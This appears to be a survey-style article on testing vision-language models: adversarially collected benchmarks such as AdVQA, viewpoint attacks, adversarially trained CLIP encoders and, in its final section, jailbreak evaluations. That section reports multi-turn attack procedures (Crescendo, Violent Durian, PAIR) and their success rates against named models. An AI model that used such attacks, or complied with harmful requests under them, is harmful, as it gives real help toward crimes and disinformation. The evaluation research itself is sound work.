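The workers submitted 75,669 questions and claimed 33,074 failures, of which the validators confirmed 28,522. Finding a confirmed failure took an average of about five tries and just under four minutes. But the totals work out to fewer than three questions per confirmed failure, so the question count may leave out some attempts.

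The ten answers also determine the score. If *n* of the ten people gave the same answer as the model, the model gets

$$\text{score} = \min\left(\frac{n}{3},\, 1\right)$$

A model can therefore earn a third of a point for an answer that only one person gave.

### How much of the difficulty do other models share?

The table compares scores on AdVQA with scores on VQA v2, the standard benchmark at the time. The "model in the loop" is the one the workers questioned.

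| Model | VQA v2 | AdVQA | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoViE+MCAN, model in the loop | 73.6% | 10.3% | −63.2 |
| MoViE+MCAN, second copy | 71.4% | 26.6% | −44.7 |
| UNITER-Large | 73.6% | 26.9% | −46.6 |
| VILLA-Base | 70.9% | 25.1% | −45.8 |
| VisualBERT | 70.4% | 28.7% | −41.7 |
| M4C, which can read text in pictures | 67.7% | 33.5% | −34.1 |
| BERT, given only the question | 39.5% | 26.9% | −12.6 |
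| People | 80.8% | 91.2% | +10.4 |

UNITER-Large and the model in the loop had the same score on VQA v2, but UNITER-Large scored almost 17 points higher on AdVQA. That gap alone could be a misleading measure of the two models' relative robustness, because the workers looked only for mistakes by the model in the loop.

The second copy of MoViE+MCAN had the same architecture but a different random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. Its score fell by 44.7 points, about as much as those of other strong models. The model in the loop lost 63 points, so roughly 45 of them reflect difficulty that other models share, and the other 18 or so are specific to that copy. The split is approximate because the two copies may have differed in more than the seed. The model in the loop scored 2.2 points higher than the second copy on VQA v2, while retraining with a new seed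 usually changed the score by about 0.3 points.

The selection of the questions explains why a copy would do better. Let *r(x)* be the share of retrained copies that fail on question *x*. If copy A fails on a question, the chance that copy B fails on it too is

$$P(\text{B fails} \mid \text{A fails}) = \frac{\mathrm{E}[r^2]}{\mathrm{E}[r]}$$

Suppose two equally good copies of a model, A and B, are tested on 100 questions. Both fail on the same 20, each has an even chance of failing on each of another 20, and neither fails on the remaining 60. Copy A fails on about 30 questions, and those become the benchmark. Copy B fails on the 20 that both fail and on about 5 of the other 10, so it scores about 17%, while copy A scores 0%. A model's score on its own failures is always close to zero, however robust the model is.

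The model in the loop scored 10.3% rather than zero because answers on which people disagreed could earn partial credit. On a set of questions where all ten people agreed, it scored about 0.1%.

Sheng and colleagues suggest that the workers had adapted to one model instance, but they also offer another explanation, involving how they chose among the versions of each model saved during training. For the other models, they chose the version that did best on AdVQA's validation questions. They couldn't do this for the model in the loop, because those questions did not exist yet. This difference probably explains only a small part of the 16-point gap between the copies. When they trained two other models on the validation questions, the models' test scores rose by only 4.4 and 5.5 points, and choosing among saved versions should help less than training does.

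The shared difficulty was partly due to real weaknesses in the models of 2021. Questions with numeric answers made up 42% of AdVQA's test set, compared with 12% of VQA v2's. About 15% of the validation questions had answers that text-recognition software could find in the picture, and the best model on AdVQA was M4C, which could read such text. Humans scored high, so it is unlikely that the models did badly because the questions were unclear.

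But scores between 25% and 29% were about what a program could get without looking at the picture. Always giving the most common answer for each type of question, such as "no" for yes-or-no questions and "2" for number questions, scored 27.4%. Researchers could therefore learn from AdVQA that all these models were weak, but very little about which was weakest.

### Rankings that depend on the adversary

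Sheng and colleagues used only one model to collect questions, so they could not compare their set with one made from another model's failures. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) made that comparison with 18 models on text-only tasks in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. In two of their four datasets, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The other two contain multiple-choice questions that require common sense.

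Phang and colleagues created the harder tests by filtering existing ones. For each of the 18 models, which they call adversaries, a program trained many simple classifiers on the model's internal representations of the texts. It removed the test examples that enough of these classifiers got right, and repeated the process until few examples qualified for removal. Phang and colleagues then scored all 18 models on each filtered test.

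Stronger adversaries generally produced tests that were harder for every model. On MNLI, one of the sentence datasets, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, no model scored above 45%, where guessing would score about 33%. The ranking of the models changed with the adversary, even when Phang and colleagues excluded each adversary's own result. Models also did especially badly on tests for which they were the adversary. None rose in the ranking on such a test, and nearly all fell several places, except the weakest, which had no room to fall.

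Some of the instability may be noise rather than bias. On the hardest filtered tests, all 18 models scored between about 35% and 45%, so neighbouring models were on average only 0.6 points apart. Even with 1,000 test examples, each score would have a standard error of about 1.5 points. A test that brings every model close to guessing can therefore change the ranking by chance, without favouring any model.

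Filtering also left the test with a larger share of examples whose labels were contentious. Five people had labelled each example in the two sentence datasets, and they agreed less on the examples that survived filtering, particularly when the adversary was strong. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. In all three cases, comparisons between models depend heavily on the labels that people agreed on least.

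AdVQA seems to have largely avoided this problem. At least three of the ten people gave the same answer on 97.7% of its validation questions, compared with 93.4% on VQA v2. This is probably because people checked every AdVQA question after the search, while Phang and colleagues' filter included no human check.

Phang and colleagues also examined two text datasets that people had written to fool a live model, as with AdVQA. They again found signs of an extra penalty for the model used to collect the data, but this evidence is weaker because only two of those models were among the 18 they tested. They recommend testing a wide range of models and not using an adversary's score to measure its dataset's difficulty. They also suggest combining several different adversaries, which might spread the penalty more evenly but would not remove the excess of contentious labels.

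### What a test made only of failures leaves out

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, raise a more basic objection, also about language tasks. If a benchmark contains only questions that one model got wrong, it may not test skills that this model has mastered, so another model may lack those skills without losing marks. Researchers could then top the leaderboard with a model that makes different mistakes, even if it makes just as many.

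Suppose model A answers 100 ordinary questions and gets 20 wrong, and somebody turns those 20 into a benchmark. Model B also gets 20 of the 100 wrong, but only 5 of those are questions that A missed. Model C gets 10 wrong, all of which A also missed.

| Model | Errors on all 100 questions | Errors on A's 20 failures | Score on the frozen set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 0% |
| B | 20 | 5 | 75% |
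| C | 10 | 10 | 50% |

Model C makes half as many errors as model B but ranks below it on the frozen set. Model B's overall error rate has two parts:

$$P(\text{B fails}) = P(\text{A fails})\,P(\text{B fails} \mid \text{A fails}) + P(\text{A passes})\,P(\text{B fails} \mid \text{A passes})$$

The frozen set contains only questions that A fails, so it misses 15 of B's 20 errors, which are on questions that A answers correctly. An evaluator can fix this by also testing both models on questions that nobody selected for difficulty.

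Bowman and Dahl prefer to compare models on conventional benchmarks, but see a role for occasional adversarial competitions. In these, people would search for each system's failures separately, so no system would have to answer questions aimed at another. They would then compare how hard it was to find valid failures for each system.

Such a competition would produce figures like AdVQA's five tries per failure. Suppose that every try on a given system has the same chance of success, and that one system takes an average of five tries and another six. That difference would reach two standard errors after about 200 completed searches per system. At four minutes per search, this is around 13 hours of work per system, much less than it took to build AdVQA.

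The comparison would be fair only if the searchers were equally skilled and put the same effort into each system, and if the validators applied the same standard to all the questions. Searchers might also get better with practice, so the order in which they test the systems should vary. Programs that write questions could replace some of the searchers, but then a system's result would partly depend on how well the program had learned to attack it.

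### Turning difficult viewpoints into a benchmark

The same issues arise when a program searches for the failures. Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AdvDreamer Unveils*, searched for viewpoints from which VLMs fail to recognize an everyday object. Six numbers describe the change to each object: three rotation angles, horizontal and vertical shifts, and a change of size. According to the supplement to the conference version, *Advdreamer Unveils* (2025), one angle could take any value, while the other two were limited to ranges of 40 and 20 degrees.

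For each photograph, the AdvDreamer program works as follows:

1. Cut out the object and fill in the background behind it.
2. Estimate the object's three-dimensional shape from the single photograph, and render it in a batch of different poses.
3. Put each version back into the background, with an image generator adjusting details such as shadows.
4. Score each picture for how weakly an image encoder connects it with the right label and for how natural it looks.
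5. Select the ten most damaging poses, keep the five most natural of those, and concentrate the next batch around them.

The search stops after 15 rounds. In symbols, it looks for a range of poses with a high average value of

$$-\log p(\text{right label} \mid \text{picture}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(s_{\text{realism}} + s_{\text{physics}}\right)$$

where the two *s* terms are scores for visual realism and physical plausibility. The paper prints the second part with a minus sign, which would reward unnatural pictures, but its results show that the program favoured natural ones.

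Without the second part, the search tends to exploit faults in the image generation, such as distorted or floating objects. A model that fails on such a picture might handle the real viewpoint correctly. The researchers therefore trained a separate model to predict naturalness, using more than 100,000 generated pictures that GPT-4o had rated and volunteers had checked.

This control improved the pictures and weakened the attack only slightly. OpenCLIP, a public model that matches pictures with text, labelled 98.0% of the original photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 48.6% on pictures from a search without the control and to 54.0% with it. On a scale from 0 to 4, GPT-4o's average rating rose from 1.60 to 2.52 for realism and from 1.39 to 2.57 for physical plausibility. But GPT-4o had also supplied the original training ratings, so this is not an independent check. On 175 test pictures,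 the naturalness model's score was within one point of a person's score 68% of the time, compared with 52% for two scores picked at random from the five possible values.

A better check is to film real objects turned to the same angles, as Ruan and colleagues did with 12 objects. OpenCLIP recognized all of them in their normal positions and none in AdvDreamer's pictures. In 3,807 frames of the real objects in the difficult poses, OpenCLIP was right 51.3% of the time. The viewpoints were therefore a real problem for the model, but the generated pictures exaggerated it. Accuracy also varied widely between objects, from 100% for the shoe to 0% for the water jug.

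The search lowered accuracy much more for some models than for others. OpenCLIP's accuracy fell from 98.0% to 62.6% with random poses, and to 18.0% with the pose at the centre of the range the search found. GPT-4o answered 75.4% of questions correctly about the original pictures, 56.3% with random poses and 50.3% with the central pose. Random changes, which a passive test could have included, therefore accounted for about 19 of the 25 points GPT-4o lost. The search may have added so little because it used a public encoder instead of GPT-4o's own.

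Ruan and colleagues also ran the search separately against OpenCLIP and BLIP, another public model. They tested both models, and others that neither search had targeted, such as SigLIP, on the resulting pictures. The table shows accuracy for the central pose and average accuracy over ten poses drawn from the range the search found.

| Model | Original pictures | Central pose, OpenCLIP search | Central pose, BLIP search | Ten poses, OpenCLIP search | Ten poses, BLIP search |
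|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 97.7% | 18.0% | 34.7% | 54.0% | 59.3% |
| BLIP | 82.7% | 30.7% | 17.3% | 48.4% | 51.3% |
| SigLIP | 95.3% | 34.0% | 34.7% | 55.3% | 59.3% |

With the central pose, BLIP looked more robust than OpenCLIP on the benchmark made from OpenCLIP's failures, and the order reversed on the one made from BLIP's. With 300 pictures, both differences are far too large to be chance. SigLIP scored nearly the same on both sets. When results were averaged over ten poses, OpenCLIP looked more robust than BLIP on both sets, so their ranking no longer depended on the source. This suggests that a frozen set is fairer when it samples from a region of difficult inputs than when it contains only the single input the search ended on.

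Ruan and colleagues then compiled 215 difficult pictures, some generated and some photographs of real objects, into a fixed benchmark called MM3DTBench. A typical question is what the object on the right side of the table is, with washing machine, remote, oven and microwave as the choices. Each model answers once with the four choices and once without them. GPT-4o ranked first of 13 models, scoring 69.3% in the multiple-choice version and 47.4% in the open version. Claude 3 ranked twelfth, with 35.8% and 24.2%.

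These results separate the strongest models from the weakest, but 215 questions are too few to rank the ones in between. The standard error of a score near 50% is about 3.4 percentage points, and CogVLM, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-VL scored within three questions of each other in the multiple-choice version. The published scores lack a baseline with the same objects in ordinary positions, so they don't show how much of a model's error is due to the viewpoint. Because the researchers used OpenCLIP to find the poses for the real objects, models with a similar image encoder may have been at a disadvantage.

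### How quickly does a frozen set become easier?

Difficulty that is specific to one trained model disappears when someone trains a new one. On AdVQA, just retraining the same architecture gained 16 points. Difficulty that models share lasts until they acquire the missing skills.

Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence of how long this took for AdVQA. In *FRAMES-VQA*, they trained PaliGemma-3B, a small VLM that Google released in 2024, on VQA v2 and tested it on 10,000 AdVQA questions. It scored 49.8%, compared with 26.9% for UNITER-Large in 2021. Between these two models, the error rate on VQA v2 roughly halved, from 26.4% to 13.7%, while on AdVQA it fell by less than a third, from 73.1% to 50.2%. The comparison is rough because the two papers used different portions of both datasets.

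AdVQA was also the hardest of the six VQA v2 variants on which Huang and colleagues tested PaliGemma. The model scored 78.9% on reworded questions and 94.4% on pictures with an irrelevant object removed. A test made from a 2020 model's failures was thus harder for a 2024 model than the variants that researchers had designed without a model. However, PaliGemma is far weaker than the leading models of 2026, so its score does not show how hard AdVQA still is for them.

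Benchmarks in general appear to age slowly and unevenly. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) studied 60 benchmarks and measured saturation, which is high when the best models' scores are close together. Average saturation increased with age and was lower for benchmarks with more questions. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that 54.5% of the benchmarks older than five years were highly saturated, compared with 42.9% of those younger than two years. The difference is not statistically significant, and these benchmarks are not specifically adversarial. Many became saturated while they were young, so age alone is a poor guide to whether a test is still useful.

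Sheng and colleagues proposed keeping AdVQA difficult by putting newer models in the loop as they appeared. Each round would then contain different questions aimed at a different model, so scores could drop from one round to the next because the questions had become harder, even if the models had improved. To tell whether the questions were harder or the models were worse, an evaluator would have to test both the old and new models on both rounds.

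## Does a model that passes one kind of test pass the other?

A model that passes one kind of test often fails the other. A VLM can keep most of its accuracy on blurred or noisy pictures and lose all of it to a pixel attack. Training a model to resist such attacks may make it do worse on foggy pictures or overlook objects in ordinary ones. The evidence for both findings is fairly good, but it comes from a few models, most of them old. Researchers don't yet know how closely the different kinds of robustness are correlated in current VLMs.

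Researchers usually study natural variation and optimized attacks separately, and *VLM-RobustBench* describes attacks as a distinct line of work. Even clean accuracy and robustness to corruption seem only loosely related. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a weak correlation between them in MMRobust-Bench, which applies 14 corruptions to seven benchmarks. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 13 VLMs in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* and found that mild corruption could raise accuracy while making the probabilities behind the answers less reliable.

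### Training an encoder to resist attacks

Adversarial training comes closest to an experiment on this question, because it deliberately improves one kind of robustness. An attack such as PGD alters the training pictures, and the model learns to handle the altered versions. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, did this with CLIP's image encoder, which the open VLM LLaVA uses to process pictures. If φ is the encoder in training and φ₀ the original, their method, FARE, minimizes

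$$L(x) = \max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} \left\| \varphi(x+\delta) - \varphi_0(x) \right\|^2$$

For each image, the method uses ten PGD steps to search for the change that moves the encoder's output furthest from the original. It then trains the encoder to bring that output back toward the original. The method needs no labels, and two passes through ImageNet take about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

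If ε were zero, the loss would be zero and the training would change nothing. The differences between FARE and CLIP therefore come from training against attacks, which used only ImageNet images. An older method, TeCoA, trains the encoder to match attacked images with their ImageNet labels. That training would change the encoder even without attacks.

Scores are percentages, and every attack has a budget of 4/255. The VQA v2 columns give results for LLaVA-1.5-7B with each encoder. The last two columns give results for the encoder alone, averaged over 13 image datasets that the fine-tuning did not use.

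| Encoder | VQA v2, unaltered | VQA v2, attacked | 13 collections, unaltered | 13 collections, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 74.5 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 71.7 | 23.0 | 67.0 | 20.5 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 68.3 | 30.5 | 61.1 | 32.4 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 63.2 | 31.7 | 54.2 | 31.9 |

The ranking of CLIP and the two versions of FARE by clean accuracy is reversed under attack. Someone who chose among them by clean accuracy would pick the model on which the attack always succeeds.

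The loss in clean accuracy varies by dataset. The FARE encoder trained at 4/255 lost 4.5 points on ImageNet and 7.7 on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Its accuracy fell from 62.6% to 18.3% on satellite photographs but rose slightly on Caltech's collection of everyday objects. With this encoder, LLaVA also lost about a quarter of its score on questions about text in pictures. The encoder seems to have kept the features useful for ImageNet and lost some of the others.

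### Robust encoders on ordinary pictures

In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) argue that FARE is limited by having to stay close to the original CLIP. They used AdvXLCLIP-L, an encoder that other researchers had trained on a huge collection of web pictures and captions to resist attacks. They built it into LLaVA-1.5-7B using LLaVA's usual two stages, which first train the layer that connects the encoder to the language model, then tune that layer and the language model on instructions and questions. In another version, they attacked the pictures during the second stage, with three PGD steps and a budget of 4/255, and left the encoder unchanged.

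The table compares these models with LLaVA using CLIP or FARE. The accuracy columns show averages over four question-answering benchmarks, and the attack is the strongest in the study, with a budget of 8/255. The corruption columns show how much of its score a model lost between the mildest and most severe versions of a corruption, averaged here over the 15 corruptions tested.

| Encoder | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Corruption loss, VQA v2 | Corruption loss, captions | POPE score |
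|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 54.5% | 0% | 12.7% | 24.3% | 86.4 |
| FARE | 48.5% | 14.2% | 18.3% | 51.6% | 77.1 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 51.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% | 35.7% | 83.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, attacks in stage two | 49.4% | 30.2% | – | – | 84.8 |

AdvXLCLIP-L did better than FARE in every column, so FARE's performance loss comes largely from its method and not from robustness itself. AdvXLCLIP-L also had far more adversarial training data, which may explain its advantage. The language model can't make up for a fragile encoder. When Malik and colleagues kept ordinary CLIP as the encoder and attacked the images in stage two, clean accuracy fell to 36.5% and accuracy under the strongest attack stayed at zero.

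The original CLIP, which had no defence against the attack, lost the least to corruption on average, but the results varied by type of corruption. On VQA v2, heavier JPEG compression lowered CLIP's score by 10.4% and FARE's by 1.9%, but raised AdvXLCLIP-L's by 0.7%. Thicker fog reduced the three scores by 7.8%, 21.0% and 17.8% respectively, and lower contrast reduced them by 13.3%, 30.7% and 37.0%. One plausible reason is that JPEG compression makes small changes to individual pixels, as an attack does, while fog and low contrast change large areas by much more than the training budget allowed. Random noise fits this explanation only partly, because AdvXLCLIP-L did better than CLIP on noisy images but FARE did worse.

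Malik and colleagues write that their encoders beat the earlier robust ones on all types of corruption, but their figures for contrast contradict this. Their measure also starts from the mildest corruption instead of the unaltered picture. A model that has already lost many correct answers at the mildest level has fewer left to lose, so it can look more robust than it is.

The last column of the table comes from POPE, which asks whether a named object is in a picture and is meant to detect hallucinated objects. The score is F1, which penalizes both inventing objects and missing them. Let *r* be the share of present objects that a model reports, and *f* the share of absent objects that it wrongly reports. Half of POPE's questions are about present objects, so

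$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{r + 1 - f}{2}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2r}{1 + r + f}$$

Malik and colleagues give both numbers, so we can solve for *r* and *f*. With CLIP, LLaVA reported about 81% of the objects that were present and 7% of those that were not. With FARE, it reported about 66% and 6%. The drop from 86.4 to 77.1 therefore comes from LLaVA missing more objects, not from more hallucination. Schlarmann and colleagues found a similar drop, from 84.5 to 76.3.

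### Natural pictures that mislead models

Corruptions are artificial, so they leave open how robust encoders handle unusual but natural pictures. The audit *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, which Jia and colleagues published in April 2026, addresses this with 22 models. They include four versions of CLIP, six of robust CLIP (four FARE and two TeCoA), and models from the SigLIP2, PaLiGemma2 and BLIP2 families. The tasks were labelling pictures, outlining objects and answering questions, and the audit used three kinds of difficult picture:

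- **Typographic images** contain misleading words. One set, RTA-100, has 1,000 photographs of objects with a wrong name physically attached, such as on a sticker.
- **ImageNet-A** has 7,500 unaltered photographs that people label correctly about 90% of the time but that ResNet-50, an older classifier, got wrong.
- **Language-induced images** come from an image generator. A program evolved the prompts, such as "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day", until a classifier misread most of the resulting pictures.

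Robust CLIP and standard CLIP had comparable scores on ImageNet, but robust CLIP was worse at labelling pictures from ImageNet-A, where it scored 34.2%, and RTA-100, where it scored 31.6%. Standard CLIP did worst on the language-induced animal pictures, with 38.3% on a ten-way choice. SigLIP2 was the most robust in nearly all the labelling tests and also in outlining objects. Added text had little effect on BLIP2's outlining, which was poor overall. Jia and colleagues conclude that training against synthetic attacks can make natural failures worse.

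The evidence from RTA-100 is the most convincing, because people attached stickers with the wrong names without searching for a particular model's failures. The result also makes sense because a sticker completely changes a small area, while robust CLIP was trained only against tiny changes spread over the whole picture. Heat maps showing which parts of a picture influenced the answer suggest that robust CLIP still relied on the added words.

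The other two sets are frozen and adversarial, with the bias described in the previous section. ImageNet-A contains images that ResNet-50 misclassified. The paper doesn't name the classifier that guided the search for language-induced pictures. If it was a version of CLIP, the search itself caused some of CLIP's poor result.

The question-answering results are weaker evidence about the encoders because Jia and colleagues combined CLIP with an older question-answering system, while the SigLIP results came from PaLiGemma2, which has a modern language model. BLIP2 versions that use the language model FLAN-T5 withstood misleading pictures better than versions that use OPT, so the language model evidently matters too.

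### Accuracy lost or accuracy left?

Two studies can also disagree about which model is more robust because they report different measures of robustness. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, published in December 2025, compares LLaVA-1.5-13B with Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision on 500 VQA v2 questions under a PGD attack. It concludes that Llama, which had much lower clean accuracy, was relatively more robust because it lost fewer points, particularly with large attack budgets. The last two columns of the table show the points lost divided by clean accuracy.

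| Budget | Accuracy left: LLaVA | Llama | Points lost: LLaVA | Llama | Share lost: LLaVA | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.4% | 42.8% | – | – | – | – |
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 36.2% | 7.0 | 6.6 | 8% | 15% |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 33.0% | 8.4 | 9.8 | 10% | 23% |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 36.2% | 10.6 | 6.6 | 12% | 15% |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 37.4% | 20.0 | 5.4 | 23% | 13% |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 31.4% | 36.0 | 10.2 | 41% | 25% |

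LLaVA has more accuracy left than Llama at every budget. Llama loses fewer points at every budget in the table except 8/255, though the difference at 2/255 is two questions. By share of clean accuracy lost, LLaVA is more robust up to 16/255 and Llama beyond that. The last row uses a new sample of questions for Llama, on which its clean accuracy was 41.6%. Accuracy left is roughly the first section's robust accuracy, and share lost is roughly an attack success rate. Comparing points lost favours weak models, because a model that starts at 42.8% can't lose more than 42.8 points.

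The experiment is too weak to show that either model is robust. Llama scored 42.8% on unaltered pictures, while Meta reports 75.2% on the full benchmark, and the researchers suspect their own prompts or settings caused the gap. The scoring was also lenient, because an answer counted as correct if it contained, or was part of, any of the human answers.

The attack also missed many failures. Every picture allowed at 8/255 is allowed at 128/255, so a thorough search can't do worse with the larger budget. Yet Llama's accuracy rose from 33.0% to 37.4% when the budget increased from 8/255 to 128/255. At 255/255 the attacker can replace the whole picture, for example with a black square, but LLaVA still scored 51.4%. Schlarmann and colleagues' stronger attack brought the smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B down to 0.0% with a budget of only 4/255.

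### How many models would settle the question?

The studies agree that ordinary CLIP has the best or nearly the best clean accuracy, but that its accuracy collapses under a strong attack. They also agree that FARE resists attacks better but does worse on several kinds of images that haven't been attacked. These findings are not independent confirmations, because Schlarmann, Malik and Jia and their colleagues all tested versions of CLIP, and the first two groups put them into the same VLM.

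The answer can also depend on which models are compared. Malik and colleagues tested eight encoders on OKVQA, a benchmark of questions that require outside knowledge. The rank correlation between clean accuracy and accuracy under the strongest attack, calculated from their results, is 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. It rises to 0.61 without the original CLIP, the only encoder not trained against attacks. Among the other seven, those with higher clean accuracy tended to have higher accuracy under attack too. With so few encoders, neither figure is precise.

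There is hardly any direct evidence for current models. VLM-RobustBench and FusionAudit both tested Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B. The 4B model's worst drop under corruption in VLM-RobustBench was smaller than the 8B model's, but FusionAudit's combined attacks overturned more of the 4B model's correct answers. The two tests used different questions, and two models are too few to establish a correlation.

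A better study would test many current models on the same questions in unaltered, corrupted and attacked form. It should compare the share of right answers that each model loses to corruption with the share it loses to attack. Comparing accuracy under corruption with accuracy under attack would be misleading, because both depend on accuracy on the unaltered questions. If corruption and attack each overturned half of every model's right answers, the two accuracies would correlate perfectly even though all the models were equally robust. The attack would also have to be strong on every architecture, or the study would partly measure how well the attack suited each model.

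For an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation ρ at the usual 5% significance level, the study needs roughly

$$n \approx 3 + \left(\frac{2.8}{\operatorname{artanh}\rho}\right)^2$$

independent models. That is about 29 for a correlation of 0.5 and 85 for 0.3. Models from one family share training data and often an encoder, so the real number would be higher. A cheap first step would be to apply VLM-RobustBench's corruptions to FusionAudit's 1,500 questions and run them on the same 18 models. Even if those models were independent, the result could reliably reveal only a correlation of about 0.6 or more.

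## What changes when the failure is unsafe compliance and not a wrong answer?

A VLM can also fail by helping with something it should refuse, such as a request for instructions to commit a crime. Researchers call an input designed to get such help a jailbreak.

Harmful requests have no reference answers, so a judge has to decide whether each reply is harmful and how harmful it is. People can reasonably disagree about this. For example, a prompt in Van Doren and Ford's *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) shows the model a political meme with false claims and asks it to turn the meme into a paragraph that could persuade a friend.

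A model could also get a perfect score by refusing everything, whereas in a question-answering test it would score zero. Let *h* be the share of harmful requests that a model complies with, and *b* the share of harmless requests that it refuses, known as its over-refusal rate. If it refuses a share *r* of all requests regardless of their content, then

$$h + b = (1 - r) + r = 1$$

A model that refuses harmful and harmless requests equally often can have any attack success rate, including zero, without being able to tell them apart. Its attack success rate and its refusal rate on harmless requests add up to 1, so only a sum below 1 is evidence that a model can tell the difference.

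Developers therefore often report both rates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) plots how safely models handle harmful requests against how helpful they are on legitimate ones, and Astra did better than earlier models on both. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but it gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. A test with only harmful requests would have missed how rarely it refused harmless ones.

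### Direct requests and adaptive attackers

*MUSE* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used both passive and adversarial tests on the same six models and 200 harmful goals, in about 11,700 runs. The passive test sent each goal to the model as a direct request. In the adversarial tests, an attacker model, GPT-4o, wrote up to ten messages per goal, taking earlier results into account. These tests followed three procedures. In Crescendo and Violent Durian, the target model sees the whole conversation. In PAIR, it sees each new message on its own, while the attacker rewrites the message based on a judge's score.

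The judge, GPT-5.2, sorted the replies into five categories. The strict success rate counts only full compliance, and the lenient rate adds replies that give incomplete but usable help. The table shows strict rates as percentages.

| Model | Direct request | Crescendo | Violent Durian | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.0 | 13 | 0 | 46 |
| GPT-4o | 3.0 | 28 | 27 | 83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.5 | 50 | 31 | 93 |
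| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.5 | 27 | 9 | 67 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.5 | 20 | 72 | 79 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 2.0 | 34 | 25 | 82 |
| Average | 3.1 | 28.5 | 27.5 | 74.8 |

The average lenient rates were 4.4% for direct requests, 72.6% for Crescendo, 36.2% for Violent Durian and 92.9% for PAIR.

The direct requests poorly predicted how well a model would resist an adaptive attacker. Qwen2.5-Omni fully complied with only one of them, fewer than any other model, but Violent Durian succeeded against it more than twice as often as against any other. Testing with one adaptive procedure is not enough either. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never fully complied under Violent Durian, but PAIR succeeded against it on almost half of the goals.

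Some of the difference between the passive and adaptive results may come from the number of attempts, because each direct text request got one try. If a request succeeds 3.1% of the time on average and the tries are independent, sending it ten times would succeed in at most

$$1 - (1 - 0.031)^{10} \approx 27\%$$

of cases. The figure would be lower if the successes were concentrated on a few easy goals. The strict rates for Crescendo and Violent Durian are close to this limit, so they are weak evidence that adapting the messages helped. PAIR's rate of 75% is far above it. The same calculation for the lenient measure gives a limit of 36%, and Crescendo reached 73%.

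The result also depends on the attacker. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3 as the attacker on 50 of the goals, Crescendo's average strict rate rose from 25% to 69%, PAIR's from 69% to 83%, and Violent Durian's from 25% to 40%. The targets and procedures were the same, so an evaluator who used only GPT-4o would have greatly underestimated how often Crescendo can succeed.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, on 7,826 harmful requests and found a similar contrast, though with text only. Requests with a fixed disguise hardly ever worked, and most of the remaining failures came from attacks that adapt over several rounds.

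### Switching between text, images and sound

All six models in MUSE accept images, and four also accept audio and video. Wang and colleagues reran Crescendo and Violent Durian with the same goals and attacker, but changed the format of the attacker's messages from turn to turn. One message might be typed text and the next a picture of text or a recording.

Switching did not consistently increase success. With it, the average strict rate was 24.0% for Crescendo and 24.1% for Violent Durian, both slightly lower than without it. Across 24 comparisons, covering two procedures, six models and both success measures, switching produced no gains with a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero, but it produced six such losses. The clearest loss was for GPT-4o under Violent Durian, where the strict rate fell by about 12 percentage points.

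Across all runs, switching made success neither faster nor more likely. Successful Crescendo attacks were shorter with switching on all six models, averaging 4.5 turns instead of 5.8 on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but these averages are misleading because they leave out the failed runs. The pictures contained only the attacker's text, so the result doesn't apply to attacks that use photographs or tuned pixels.

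### The same prompts on two generations of models

A fixed set of prompts lets an evaluator compare one generation of models with the next. Van Doren and Ford's study, published in September 2025, became the first half of such a comparison. Its 26 red teamers, people experienced in attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses, wrote 726 prompts about illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour. Half of the prompts combined text with an image, and each of these had a text-only equivalent. Four models answered all the prompts, and 17 people rated how harmful the replies were without knowing which model had written them. This was a passive test, although the prompts were adversarial in content.

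About 11% of attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 3.5, 19% against GPT-4o, 39% against Qwen VL Plus and 62% against Pixtral 12B. Text-only prompts were slightly more effective overall than prompts with images, contrary to what the researchers had expected, but prompts with images were more effective against Qwen VL Plus.

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, February 2026) reports results for the same prompts on four successor models. The table shows the attack success rate (%) for the older and newer model in each family.

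| Models | Image and text | Text only | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 9 → 27 | 30 → 26 | 19 → 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 5 → 19 | 12 → 20 | 9 → 19 |
| Pixtral 12B → Large | 61 → 50 | 63 → 60 | 62 → 55 |
| Qwen VL Plus → Omni | 47 → 35 | 31 → 33 | 39 → 34 |

The paper's main text gives different rates for some older models, but the figures in the table match the changes the paper reports for each family.

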